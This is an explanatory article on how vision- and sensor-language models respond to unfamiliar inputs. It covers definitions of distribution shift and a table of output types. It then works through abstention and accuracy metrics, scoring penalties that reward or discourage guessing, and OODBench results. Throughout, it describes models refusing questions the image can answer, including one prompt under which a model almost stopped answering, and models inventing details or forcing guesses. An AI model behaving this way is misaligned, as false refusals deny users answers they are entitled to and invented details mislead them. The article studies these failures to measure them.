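# How multimodal language models behave on out-of-distribution inputs: unrelated content, spurious additions and refusals

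## What is an out-of-distribution input, and what kinds of wrong answer does it produce?

A multimodal language model takes images, sound or sensor signals as well as text, and answers in text. A model that works with images or video is usually called a vision-language model. One that works with measured signals, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity) or motion data from a watch, is called a sensor-language model. All of these models learn from a very large but finite set of examples. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those examples in its appearance, its content or how it pairs with the question. A sonar image of a seabed may be out of distribution, and so may an ordinary holiday photograph paired with a question about somebody's blood pressure.

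The model will normally output something in either case. The output may be right, or may sensibly admit that the photograph isn't enough to answer the question. It can also be text about another subject, an invented detail, a phrase vague enough to suit any picture, or a refusal to answer a question that can be answered from the picture. A rough account of how the model turns a picture into text helps explain why all of these are possible.

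### From signal to text

*Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that most of these models follow. An encoder turns the image or sound into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). Developers normally train the encoder beforehand; for images it is often CLIP or SigLIP, and for sound it is often a speech recogniser such as Whisper. A connector, often just a single linear projection, then maps the vectors into the space where the language model represents its own tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model takes the mapped vectors and the question's tokens as input and produces the answer one token at a time.

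*From Mirage to Grounding* (2026), a paper on turning circuit diagrams into code, writes this last step as a product. With I for the image, T for the text of the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | I, T) = P(y₁ | I, T) × P(y₂ | y₁, I, T) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, I, T)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the image, the prompt and everything generated so far. No factor represents whether the image is relevant to the prompt. Training raises or lowers the probability of "I cannot tell from this image" as it does for any other string of tokens. Part of that training is visual instruction tuning, which *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes as adjusting the model's parameters to minimise the sum of −log P over the tokens of example answers. This makes the example answers more probable,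 whatever kind of answers they are.

Sensor models have the same layout with a different front end. One variant of *OpenTSLM* (2025), a family of models for ECGs, motion data and sleep recordings, cuts the signal into patches of equal length, turns each patch into a vector and maps the vectors into the language model's input space. Rescaling the signal to the encoder's input range of −1 to 1 removes its original scale, so the prompt includes the recording's mean, standard deviation and time scale as text. In another variant, the signal stays out of the token sequence and the language model's layers access it through a separate attention mechanism. Some earlier systems skip the encoder and write the readings out as digits.

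A few recent models have no separate encoder for images or sound either. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts images into squares of 48 by 48 pixels and sound into windows of 40 milliseconds, then feeds each piece through one linear projection straight into the language model. Harwath and colleagues found that the first 12 of the model's 48 layers represent an image or a sound in almost the same way whatever accompanies it. These layers therefore act roughly like a separate encoder, so the three-part description is still a fair guide.

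### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The standard definitions come from classification. They compare the distribution of the training data with the distribution that the model meets in use. Write x for the input and y for the right answer. Under covariate shift the inputs change and the relation between input and answer does not:

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), while P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x)

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), a survey, gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", although the picture looks different from the training pictures. A blurred photograph of a cat is a similar case.

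Semantic shift concerns the answers, and its definitions differ. For Tamang and colleagues, it occurs when P_train(y | x) ≠ P_test(y | x), as when a classifier for cats and dogs receives a fox. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, requires that the training and test sets share no labels, Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅, so that no test label had any probability in training. Both definitions cover the fox. If a hospital lowers the heart rate at which it calls a trace abnormal, however, the traces and the labels stay the same but some of the right answers change, which is semantic shift only under the first definition. A test set of dogs and foxes also fails the *OODBench* condition, because dogs were in the training set, even though foxes were not. For models that answer in free text, a looser definition is more useful, in which semantic shift occurs when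 the content lies outside the categories that the model or the prompt provides for.

A multimodal model also has more than one input that can shift. Oh and colleagues distinguish between shifts in the images, shifts in the text, and joint shifts, in which both change and the relation between them may change too. Their formula for joint shifts compares distributions over image-question pairs, so it would also register the holiday photograph with the blood-pressure question, where the image and the question are each familiar but the pairing is odd.

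### Why nobody can draw the line

Every one of these conditions contains P_train, and for most current models hardly anyone outside the developer knows what that is. When models were trained on ImageNet, a curated set of labelled photographs, researchers could add blur or noise to the test images and be fairly confident that the training images had neither. ImageNet-C, long the standard test of this kind, works that way. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched for the same corruptions in LAION-400M, a public collection of images from the web, and easily found them. A model that scores well on ImageNet-C may therefore be robust, or it may have been trained on many blurred photographs.

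Their replacement test uses six highly artificial distortions, including mosaics made of other pictures. To check that these images are further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, they computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a neural network's feature space. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new test and about 40 for ImageNet-C. These distances can rank the test sets, but they don't give a threshold beyond which an image counts as out-of-distribution, and they could be computed only because LAION is public.

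Lin and colleagues point out that most mainstream vision-language models are closed, or open only in their parameters, so that outsiders cannot check an image against the training set. Full access would not remove the difficulty either. These models work with an open vocabulary, and an open vocabulary has no edge at which a concept becomes new. (Their own benchmark goes by whether an object fits the main content of the scene and has its usual form.)

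Researchers can choose where to draw the boundary. Oh and colleagues count the instruction-tuning data as in-distribution, which is workable for an open model such as LLaVA but ignores what the encoder and the language model learned earlier. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a different definition, developed for CLIP, in which an image is out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of the classes the user has listed. This definition does not depend on the training data. If a user lists "cat" and "dog", a photograph of a fox is out-of-distribution until the user adds "fox", even though the model stays the same.

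### Three questions about the input and the prompt

Because the boundary depends on the user's request, an input can be judged against that request directly. Wang and Nalisnick (2025) take roughly this approach in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* They accept that large models may no longer face a clear-cut boundary, and ask instead whether the input is visually ambiguous or anomalous for the task in the prompt. In one example, they gave Qwen 2.5 3B, a small vision-language model, a picture of random lines and told it to classify the ECG as normal or abnormal. It answered "normal" and described regular P, QRS and T waves, which is clearly wrong even without knowing what Qwen was trained on. When the prompt also permitted "unknown" for anything that did not look like an ECG, it answered "unknown". This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur.

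An input may also be clear, and of the right kind, and yet insufficient for the question. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *MMOOC*, a benchmark of more than 41,000 image-question pairs, around this test: does the image, together with general world knowledge, support a reliable answer? They list five ways in which it may not:

- The picture or the wording is ambiguous.
- The question presupposes something that the picture does not show.
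- The answer lies behind an object, outside the frame or in some uncertain physical relation.
- A logical or mathematical problem lacks the evidence for a definite conclusion.
- The answer needs particular facts, such as who a person is or when someone took the photograph.

They also include cases that look just as awkward but can still be answered. The prompt may contain a misleading premise that does not affect the answer, only part of the question may be answerable, or the image may conflict with the story in the prompt but still show the fact needed to answer the question. A blanket refusal is a mistake in all of these cases. Miyai and colleagues describe a related task, unsolvable problem detection, in which the correct option is missing from a multiple-choice list, all the options are irrelevant, or the image does not match the question.

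Ambiguity, anomaly and sufficiency are useful to ask about because a person with the image and the prompt can usually judge them. However, they are different from whether an input is out of distribution. A sharp photograph of a kitchen is familiar but insufficient for answering what is in the closed refrigerator, while a sonar image may be very unfamiliar and still contain everything the question requires. Benchmarks of unanswerable questions therefore overlap with tests of distribution shift but do not measure the same thing.

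### The kinds of output

In an invented example, a model trained almost entirely on ordinary colour photographs receives a thermal image, taken at night, of a horse in an empty field. The user asks, "What animal is this, and what colour is its coat?" The outline is plainly a horse's, but the image doesn't show the coat's colour because the camera recorded heat. A good answer names the horse and says that the colour isn't visible. The table gives one invented example of each other type of answer.

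| Type of output | Definition | Invented output |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated content | Addresses neither the question nor the input | "Regular stretching helps to prevent back pain." |
| Spurious addition | A detail in an otherwise relevant answer that the input does not support | "A horse with its foal. The coat colour does not show in a thermal image." |
| Generic filler | So general that it would fit almost any input | "The image shows a subject with some interesting contrasts." |
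| Forced answer | A definite answer to a question that the input does not settle | "A horse with a chestnut coat." |
| Non-answer: abstention | No answer, rightly, because the input does not settle the question | "I cannot tell the colour of the coat." |
| Non-answer: false refusal | No answer to a question that the input does settle | "I cannot tell what animal this is." |

The question has two halves because one undivided question could not produce both an abstention and a false refusal. A non-answer is a false refusal if the input contains enough information to answer the question, and an abstention if it doesn't. An empty reply or a request to upload the image is also a non-answer, and here it would be a false refusal on the half about the animal. The table leaves out "a cow" because it is an ordinary error, a wrong answer to a question that can be answered from the image.

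Other classifications use slightly different categories. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses "extrinsic hallucination" for content that is not present in the input or knowledge source, which is close to spurious addition. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy for training hallucination detectors, has a category for output that performs a different task from the one in the prompt. This category is similar to unrelated content but broader, because it includes output that is still about the input, such as a summary when the prompt asked for a translation.

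The borders between these classes are not sharp. Suppose the image shows a horse and the output is "a large, warm animal standing in the open". This could be filler, since it would fit a cow or a deer equally well, or it could be an accurate description of what little the image makes clear. One test is whether the sentence would be false of most other pictures. It would be false of a car park or a bowl of soup, whereas "a subject with some interesting contrasts" is true of nearly any picture. The classification also depends on how clear the image is. If the horse takes up a dozen pixels, the cautious sentence may be as good as the image allows. If the outline is plain, the sentence omits something that can be seen, and a strict scorer might count it as a non-answer. A list of stock phrases is therefore not enough to classify outputs, because the same words can belong to different classes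 for different images.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models refuse, offers a rule that helps with some of these cases. It classifies responses as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance by how much of the request they fulfil, regardless of any stated intention to comply or refuse, because responses sometimes begin with a refusal and then fulfil the request. Under this rule, "I am unable to identify animals, but this looks like a horse" answers half of the question.

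### Hallucination on familiar inputs, and refusals on other grounds

All of these failures can also occur on familiar inputs. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test with a greeting card that reads "FELICIDADES". LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older open model, returned "FELIZ NAVIDAD" (Merry Christmas), while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro got the word right. The prompt wrapped the request in a story about an autumn afternoon, but a printed greeting card is a familiar kind of image. Huo's thesis, *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025), identifies the language prior (what the model would answer from the text alone) as one of the main causes of hallucination, even on simple questions. Lin and colleagues also note that not all hallucinations come from distribution shift. An invented detail in the description of a strange image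 therefore doesn't prove that the strangeness caused it. One would also need to know how often the model invents details when describing comparable familiar images.

Refusals need a similar distinction. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) separate refusals based on inability, such as missing context, a missing input or output channel or a missing skill, from refusals on legal, privacy or explicit-content grounds. Only inability is relevant to unfamiliar inputs, but both kinds of reason can apply at once. If a prompt asks for the name of a stranger in a photograph, the image does not determine the answer, and a privacy rule may also forbid giving one. A benchmark would score the refusal as a correct abstention whichever reason caused it.

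Refusals don't always state a reason. Li and colleagues sorted refusals by stated reason (lack of capacity, the provider's policy, the ethics of the request, or none) in the responses of 16 models to 200 harmful text prompts. Most of the models mainly gave ethical reasons. A bare "I can't help with that" in reply to the thermal image could be for any of these reasons. In 2% of the cases Li and colleagues studied, the only response was an error message indicating that a safety filter had blocked the request. If researchers count empty replies as failures to interpret an image, they may be including some blocked requests.

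## How are unrelated answers, additions and refusals counted?

Nearly every published figure for these failures is a ratio of a few counts. A researcher labels each input as answerable or unanswerable, and each reply as an answer or a non-answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of text-only models, calls the four combinations true commitment, false commitment, true abstention and false abstention. False commitment is another name for a forced answer, and false abstention is another name for a false refusal. Answers to answerable inputs also need to be marked right or wrong.

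### Two models on one test

Suppose a test has 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable inputs. Model A answers all 100 and gets 40 right. Only answerable inputs have right answers, so Model A makes 10 ordinary errors on those and gives 50 forced answers, which are answers to unanswerable inputs. Model B declines 45 unanswerable and 20 answerable inputs and gets 27 of its 35 answers right, so it makes 3 ordinary errors and gives 5 forced answers.

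In the formulas below, N is the number of inputs, of which N_a are answerable and N_u are unanswerable. R is the number of right answers. D is the number of inputs the model declines to answer, of which D_a are answerable and D_u are unanswerable.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | R / N | 40% | 27% |
| Accuracy with credit for abstention | (R + D_u) / N | 40% | 72% |
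| Accuracy on answerable inputs | R / N_a | 80% | 54% |
| Refusal rate | D / N | 0% | 65% |
| False-refusal rate | D_a / N_a | 0% | 40% |
| Abstention recall | D_u / N_u | 0% | 90% |
| Abstention precision | D_u / D | undefined | 69% |
| Coverage | (N − D) / N | 100% | 35% |
| Selective accuracy | R / (N − D) | 40% | 77% |
| Dual accuracy | pairs with both halves right / all pairs | 0% | 44% to 54% |

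Model A has higher plain accuracy and coverage and fewer false refusals, while Model B has higher selective accuracy and does better on every metric that gives credit for abstention. Neither a higher nor a lower refusal rate is always better, since a perfect model would refuse exactly half of this test.

Two of these measures are often both called accuracy. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts both correct answers and correct abstentions as accurate, whereas most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. When correct abstentions count, the score also depends on the share of inputs that are answerable. If the test had 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable inputs, and each model handled each kind as it did before, Model A would score 72% and Model B about 58%, which reverses their order. On the original test, a program that declined every input would score 50%, higher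 than Model A.

Dual accuracy guards against this. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, and gives credit only if the model answers the first correctly and declines the second. A model that always answers or always declines scores zero. If the 100 inputs in the example form 50 such pairs, Model B got between 22 and 27 pairs fully right. It answered 27 solvable questions correctly and failed to decline 5 unsolvable ones, but the totals don't show how many of those 5 were paired with the 27.

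When inputs don't come in pairs, the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable inputs (a) and abstention recall (u), 2au / (a + u), serves a similar purpose. It is 0 for Model A and 67.5% for Model B. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) used it on UNK-VQA, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions about images. When the prompt for LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, an older open model, included an instruction to decline if the evidence was insufficient, accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 33.2% to 93.8%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 6.1%. An ordinary average of the two would have risen from about 35% to 50%. The harmonic mean fell from 35.2% to 11.5%, which better reflects that the model had almost stopped answering.

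Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, applied recall and precision to text-only models on a large scale. They used 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, covering unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts, subjective questions and missing context or intent. For some mathematics and science problems, they made the unanswerable version by deleting everything before the final question. They also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which would be 78% for Model B. Their main results use recall alone, because precision was generally high in the models they tested. Recall alone would make Model B look better than it is, because its 90% recall doesn't reflect the 40% of answerable inputs it declined.

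### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage and selective accuracy usually move in opposite directions. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, brought the standard way of studying this trade-off to questions about images. Their models produced an answer and a confidence score, and a separate rule let the answer through only if the confidence reached a threshold γ. With g = 1 for an answered input and g = 0 for a declined one, the two quantities are:

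coverage = Σ g / N

risk = Σ (1 − accuracy of the answer) × g / Σ g

Risk is one minus selective accuracy. Plotting risk against coverage for every value of γ gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it summarises the curve in one number. We have only one point for each model, 60% risk at 100% coverage for Model A and 23% risk at 35% coverage for Model B. To compare them fairly, we would need Model A's confidence scores, so that we could raise its threshold until it also answered only 35 inputs.

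The models that Whitehead and colleagues tested were more than 70% accurate on the standard VQA v2 dataset. But with the models' own probabilities as the measure of confidence, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions when risk was held to 1%. A separately trained confidence estimator raised one model's coverage from 6.8% to 15.6%. These models are long out of date, but the method is still used. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that, on 300 questions about videos, risk fell from 23.6% at 98.7% coverage to 9.4% at 63.7% and 1.9% at 17.3%.

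Such curves can overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs. Reading off the highest coverage at 1% risk means using the test answers to choose the threshold, and those answers aren't available when the model is in use. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) notes that a threshold set for a given risk level does not carry over to out-of-distribution data. *Lost in Contrast* (2026) points out that risk is also undefined when a model declines every question, so it means little without coverage.

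### When an answer is worth giving

A single score that weighs errors against refusals requires a price for errors. Give +1 for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p(1 + k) − k

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and declining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the probability of being correct, p, is greater than k / (1 + k). This threshold is 50% for k = 1, 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. Whitehead and colleagues call the average of such scores effective reliability. Their version also gives partial credit when only some human annotators agree with the answer.

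On the test above, Model A scores 40 − 60k and Model B scores 27 − 8k. The two are equal at k = 0.25, so Model A scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a quarter of the credit for a right one. At k = 1, Model A scores −20 and Model B scores +19. If k exceeds 3.375, Model B's score is negative, and a program that declined everything would do better. At k = 3.375, the threshold is 77%, which is Model B's selective accuracy. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer from retrieved documents, uses k = 4, which would give Model B a score of −5.

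### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Plain accuracy is the case k = 0, where the threshold is zero and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 on average and "I don't know" scores nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstention, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine used this kind of grading. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit.

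Published scores show this effect. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini declines often and makes far fewer errors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar case within one model. After training against false statements, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, another factual test. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy fell slightly.

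Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and models by such scores, so the scoring shapes the models. *KARL* (2026) gives direct evidence for the training part of this claim. When a model's reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstention dropped to zero early in training. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, abstention instead rose rapidly and accuracy fell. Rewards can evidently change how often a model declines, but getting it to decline the right questions is harder. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that changing a benchmark's scoring directly affects training only when the benchmark is also used as training data.

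Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. With a prompt that ruled out abstaining, a variant that picked the better of the two answers raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.73.

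*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that hallucination follows from the architecture, since these models represent associations among tokens rather than facts, and that only an external check can eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues partly agree. They also trace the origin of false statements to the first stage of training, and they propose new scoring to discourage models from making such statements when they could abstain. An online commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) raises a more practical objection, that nobody would use a model that answered "I don't know" more than half the time. That is an argument for a small k, which may suit someone who is looking for ideas and prefers a guess, but probably not someone asking about a dose.

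Models may not follow a stated penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty up to 100 for ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the models still answered almost every question. Applying the k / (1 + k) rule externally to the confidence each model reported improved the average score of all ten on a very hard exam. The scores were still negative, so declining every question would have scored higher.

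*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the effect of the penalty separately from that of the surrounding wording, in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated the confidence threshold directly. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by −0.8 percentage points. Without it, the higher threshold lowered abstention. The larger models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did abstain more at higher thresholds, although at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero without the two-answer precaution. All of these tests used only text, and the models tested have been replaced by newer ones. The arithmetic applies equally to images and sound, but a high refusal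 rate under a stated penalty isn't evidence that the model took the penalty into account.

### Sorting free-text replies

Every formula so far works only once someone has sorted the replies. Older automatic scores compare the output's wording with a reference text. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarisation, usually measures how much of the reference occurs in the output. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* notes that neither captures factual consistency, and an invented example shows why.

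If the reference is "a horse stands in an empty field", the output "a cow stands in an empty field" shares six of its seven words, while "one horse, alone on open grass" shares only one. An output that repeats the reference and adds "with its foal" still scores 100% on word-level ROUGE, because it contains every reference word. An abstention such as "I cannot tell" shares no words with the reference, and neither does a sentence about back pain, so word-overlap scores don't distinguish abstentions from unrelated content.

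Many benchmarks instead extract the answer with a parser, a small program that follows fixed rules. If the rule takes the first capital letter from A to D, "A clear answer isn't possible" becomes option A. If it searches for the word "horse", "a horse, a cow or perhaps a deer" is marked correct. Parsing failures can also make a model seem more cautious than it is. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* counts a reply as an abstention if the parser can't read it. Only 3 of 300 replies were unreadable there, but under the same rule a model that produced unrelated text for strange images would seem cautious.

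Silence is also hard to classify. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back from actions they should not take. In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no critical action but gave no explanation. The benchmark counts this as failure because the user learns nothing from it. Counting it as success raises Kimi K2.5's paired score by 24.1 percentage points and changes the ranking of the 17 models.

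Hedged replies fall between answers and non-answers. Kirichenko and colleagues count expressions of uncertainty and partial answers as abstention, so "probably a horse, but the image is dark" might qualify. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. A parser that treated every hedge as a refusal would therefore discard many right answers. It would also keep most of the wrong answers, since 75.3% of them had no hedge.

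### Checking the judge

Researchers now often sort replies with a judge model, a language model that reads the question and the reply and returns a label. They usually check the judge by labelling a sample by hand and counting how often it agrees. Moon used 240 randomly chosen replies, labelled without knowledge of which model had written each reply or which grader had assigned which label, with a Claude model as second rater. The judge agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of the replies, and a fixed string-matching rule agreed on 83.8%. Replacing the judge with the string-matching rule changed the outcome of two of the study's hypothesis tests.

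Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common. If 90% of replies are answers, a judge that never reports a refusal agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for the judge that never reports a refusal and was 0.95 for Moon's judge.

Kirichenko and colleagues' judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, was 88% accurate on a hand-labelled sample of replies from two models. If it mislabelled 12% of refusals as answers and 12% of answers as refusals, Model A, which never declines, would appear to decline 12% of the unanswerable inputs. Model B, which declines 90% of them, would appear to decline about 80%. The measured gap would be 68 percentage points instead of 90. A judge's errors may also be biased rather than random. Kalai and colleagues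 warn that a judge may mark an incorrect bluff as correct. Checking a judge on ordinary replies therefore gives only limited evidence of how it handles the odder text that unfamiliar inputs can produce.

Counting spurious additions requires a judge model or a person who can see the input as well as the answer key. If the key is "horse", then "a horse with its foal" is marked right even if the input shows no foal, so some of Model B's 27 right answers could contain invented details. Additions can be measured as the share of answers with at least one unsupported detail, or as the share of all details that are unsupported. The choice matters for long descriptions. An answer with one invention among ten details and an answer with one among two count the same under the first measure, but their rates under the second are 10% and 50%. Unrelated content needs its own label, because accuracy counts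 it like any other error.

### Baselines without the image or signal

To interpret a model's score, one needs to know what it could score without looking at the image. The simplest baseline is chance. In *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on pictures of mazes, knots and similar puzzles, and computed the expected score of random legal answers, which was 7.9% on the reasoning tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.5%, but seven of the 13 models scored below chance. On a furniture-assembly task with five options, Llama 4 Maverick scored 24%, little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

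Fixed replies also need checking, because a model that gives the same answer to every input can still score well. If 70 of 100 heart traces in a test are normal, a model that always answers "normal" is 70% accurate. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) cites a finding that an agent returning only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents, and outscored GPT-4o.

A question-only baseline measures the language prior by giving the model the text without the image or signal. If Model A still got 30 of its 40 answers right in this condition, the test would show little about its vision. The baseline can also show whether the wording alone indicates which questions are unanswerable, in which case high abstention recall need not involve the image. A blank-input test keeps an image or signal but replaces its content with zeros or noise. Using both tests is sensible because a model may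 respond to a missing file by asking for it, and a black rectangle is itself an unusual input.

The prompt for these baselines should depend on what they measure. It should require a best guess when the aim is to measure the language prior, because a model that declines to answer on every blank image scores zero, however well it could have guessed. If the aim is to count forced answers, the prompt should let the model decline, and any definite claim about the missing content counts against it.

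## How far does accuracy fall when images look different from the training data?

In *OODBench*, a large test with ordinary photographs, Lin and colleagues found that accuracy was 22 to 33 percentage points lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. However, the unfamiliar set was probably also harder in other ways, and it is difficult to build two sets that differ only in familiarity. Studies that alter an image and then repeat the same question avoid much of this problem. They find that most alterations lower accuracy only slightly, but a few lower it a lot.

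### Objects that models overlook

Lin and colleagues look for unfamiliar content in everyday scenes. They count an object as out-of-distribution if it has little to do with the picture's main subject, such as a book in a wide view of a living room, or if it has an unusual form, such as a skateboard shaped like a cake. They reason that training captions mostly describe the main subject in its usual form, so models get little training in connecting anything else with its name.

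To find such objects automatically, they use CLIP and BLIP-2, two older models that score how well a text fits an image. The scores stand in for pointwise mutual information (PMI). For an image x and a category c, such as "book", this is

PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))]

It is high when the image and the category occur together more often than chance would predict. The link to the scores comes from how such models learn, which is by picking the true caption of an image from a list of candidates. The best possible strategy gives each candidate a probability proportional to p(c | x) / p(c), and the logarithm of that ratio is the PMI. A perfectly trained model would therefore give the score

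f(x, c) = τ PMI(x, c) + b(x)

where τ is a constant and b(x) depends only on the image. Within one image, ranking categories by score is then the same as ranking them by PMI.

An object becomes a candidate if its score is below 0.05 or if another category scores higher. Objects that both CLIP and BLIP-2 flag form the hard set, objects that only one of them flags form the simple set, and people check samples of the result. The images come from COCO and LVIS, which contain everyday photographs, and from nuScenes and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes for research on self-driving cars. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items, 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard. Each object appears in two questions with opposite answers ("Does this image contain a book?" and "Does this image not contain a book?"), so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The in-distribution set consists of random image-category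 pairs that neither model flagged.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Simple set | Hard set | Drop to hard set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% | 21.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 26.5 |
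| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 26.8 |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 89.1% | 64.4% | 61.1% | 28.0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 90.9% | 69.6% | 59.1% | 31.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 33.2 |

All ten models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Random guessing would score 50%, so the drops are larger than they look. If GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it could not work out the answer, 92% accuracy would mean it could work out 84% of the answers, and 65% accuracy would mean it could work out 30%.

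Accuracy also depends on where the images come from. Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered 77.7% of the hard items from COCO, 57.6% of those from nuScenes and 49.1% of those from LVIS, which has much finer categories.

Most of the errors are failures to notice an object in the image. LLaVA-NeXT's recall, the share of questions it answered correctly when the right answer was "yes", fell from 84% to 41%. For DeepSeek-VL2, the paper reports 77% recall and 30% precision on the hard set, but these numbers are consistent with the model's accuracy only if they are swapped, so its recall was probably 30%. Overlooking an object is an ordinary error, and a yes-or-no test can't show whether the same models would invent details or decline to answer if they could respond freely.

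The scoring adds some noise because it searches each reply for "yes" or "no". In one of the paper's examples, the image shows a room with a book, and the question is whether the image does not contain a book. GPT-4o answered "No, the image does not contain a book." The keyword rule would count this as right, although the sentence is false. A reply can also be scored as wrong when the model has recognised what is in the image. When GPT-4o had to reason step by step about whether a street scene did not contain a person, it described the pedestrians and cyclists but mishandled the negation and answered "Yes".

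This makes the results for step-by-step prompts hard to interpret. The prompts raised accuracy on the hard set by about 10 points for Gemini and InternVL2, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the in-distribution set from 92% to 78%. Longer replies allow more confusion over the negated question and more errors from the keyword rule.

Lin and colleagues also asked the models to count objects and compare the counts. GPT-4o counted correctly in only 48% of the in-distribution cases and 36% of the hard out-of-distribution ones.

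### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

One objection is that these items were selected to be hard. If researchers select objects that two vision models score badly, other vision models will probably do badly on them too, whether or not the objects are unfamiliar. The comparison set increases the effect because it leaves out everything that CLIP or BLIP-2 flagged. The reported drop is therefore the gap between items that are easy for those models and items that are hard for them. Comparing against a random sample of all objects would probably give a lower baseline and a smaller drop.

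Lin and colleagues reply with a comparison to conventional hard samples. They ran an object detector, YOLOv8, on COCO and kept the detections with the highest value of

h = (1 − p)² × (−log p)

where p is the detector's probability for its own best guess, so that h is high when the detector is unsure. They then tested nine models on these samples and on the hard set from COCO.

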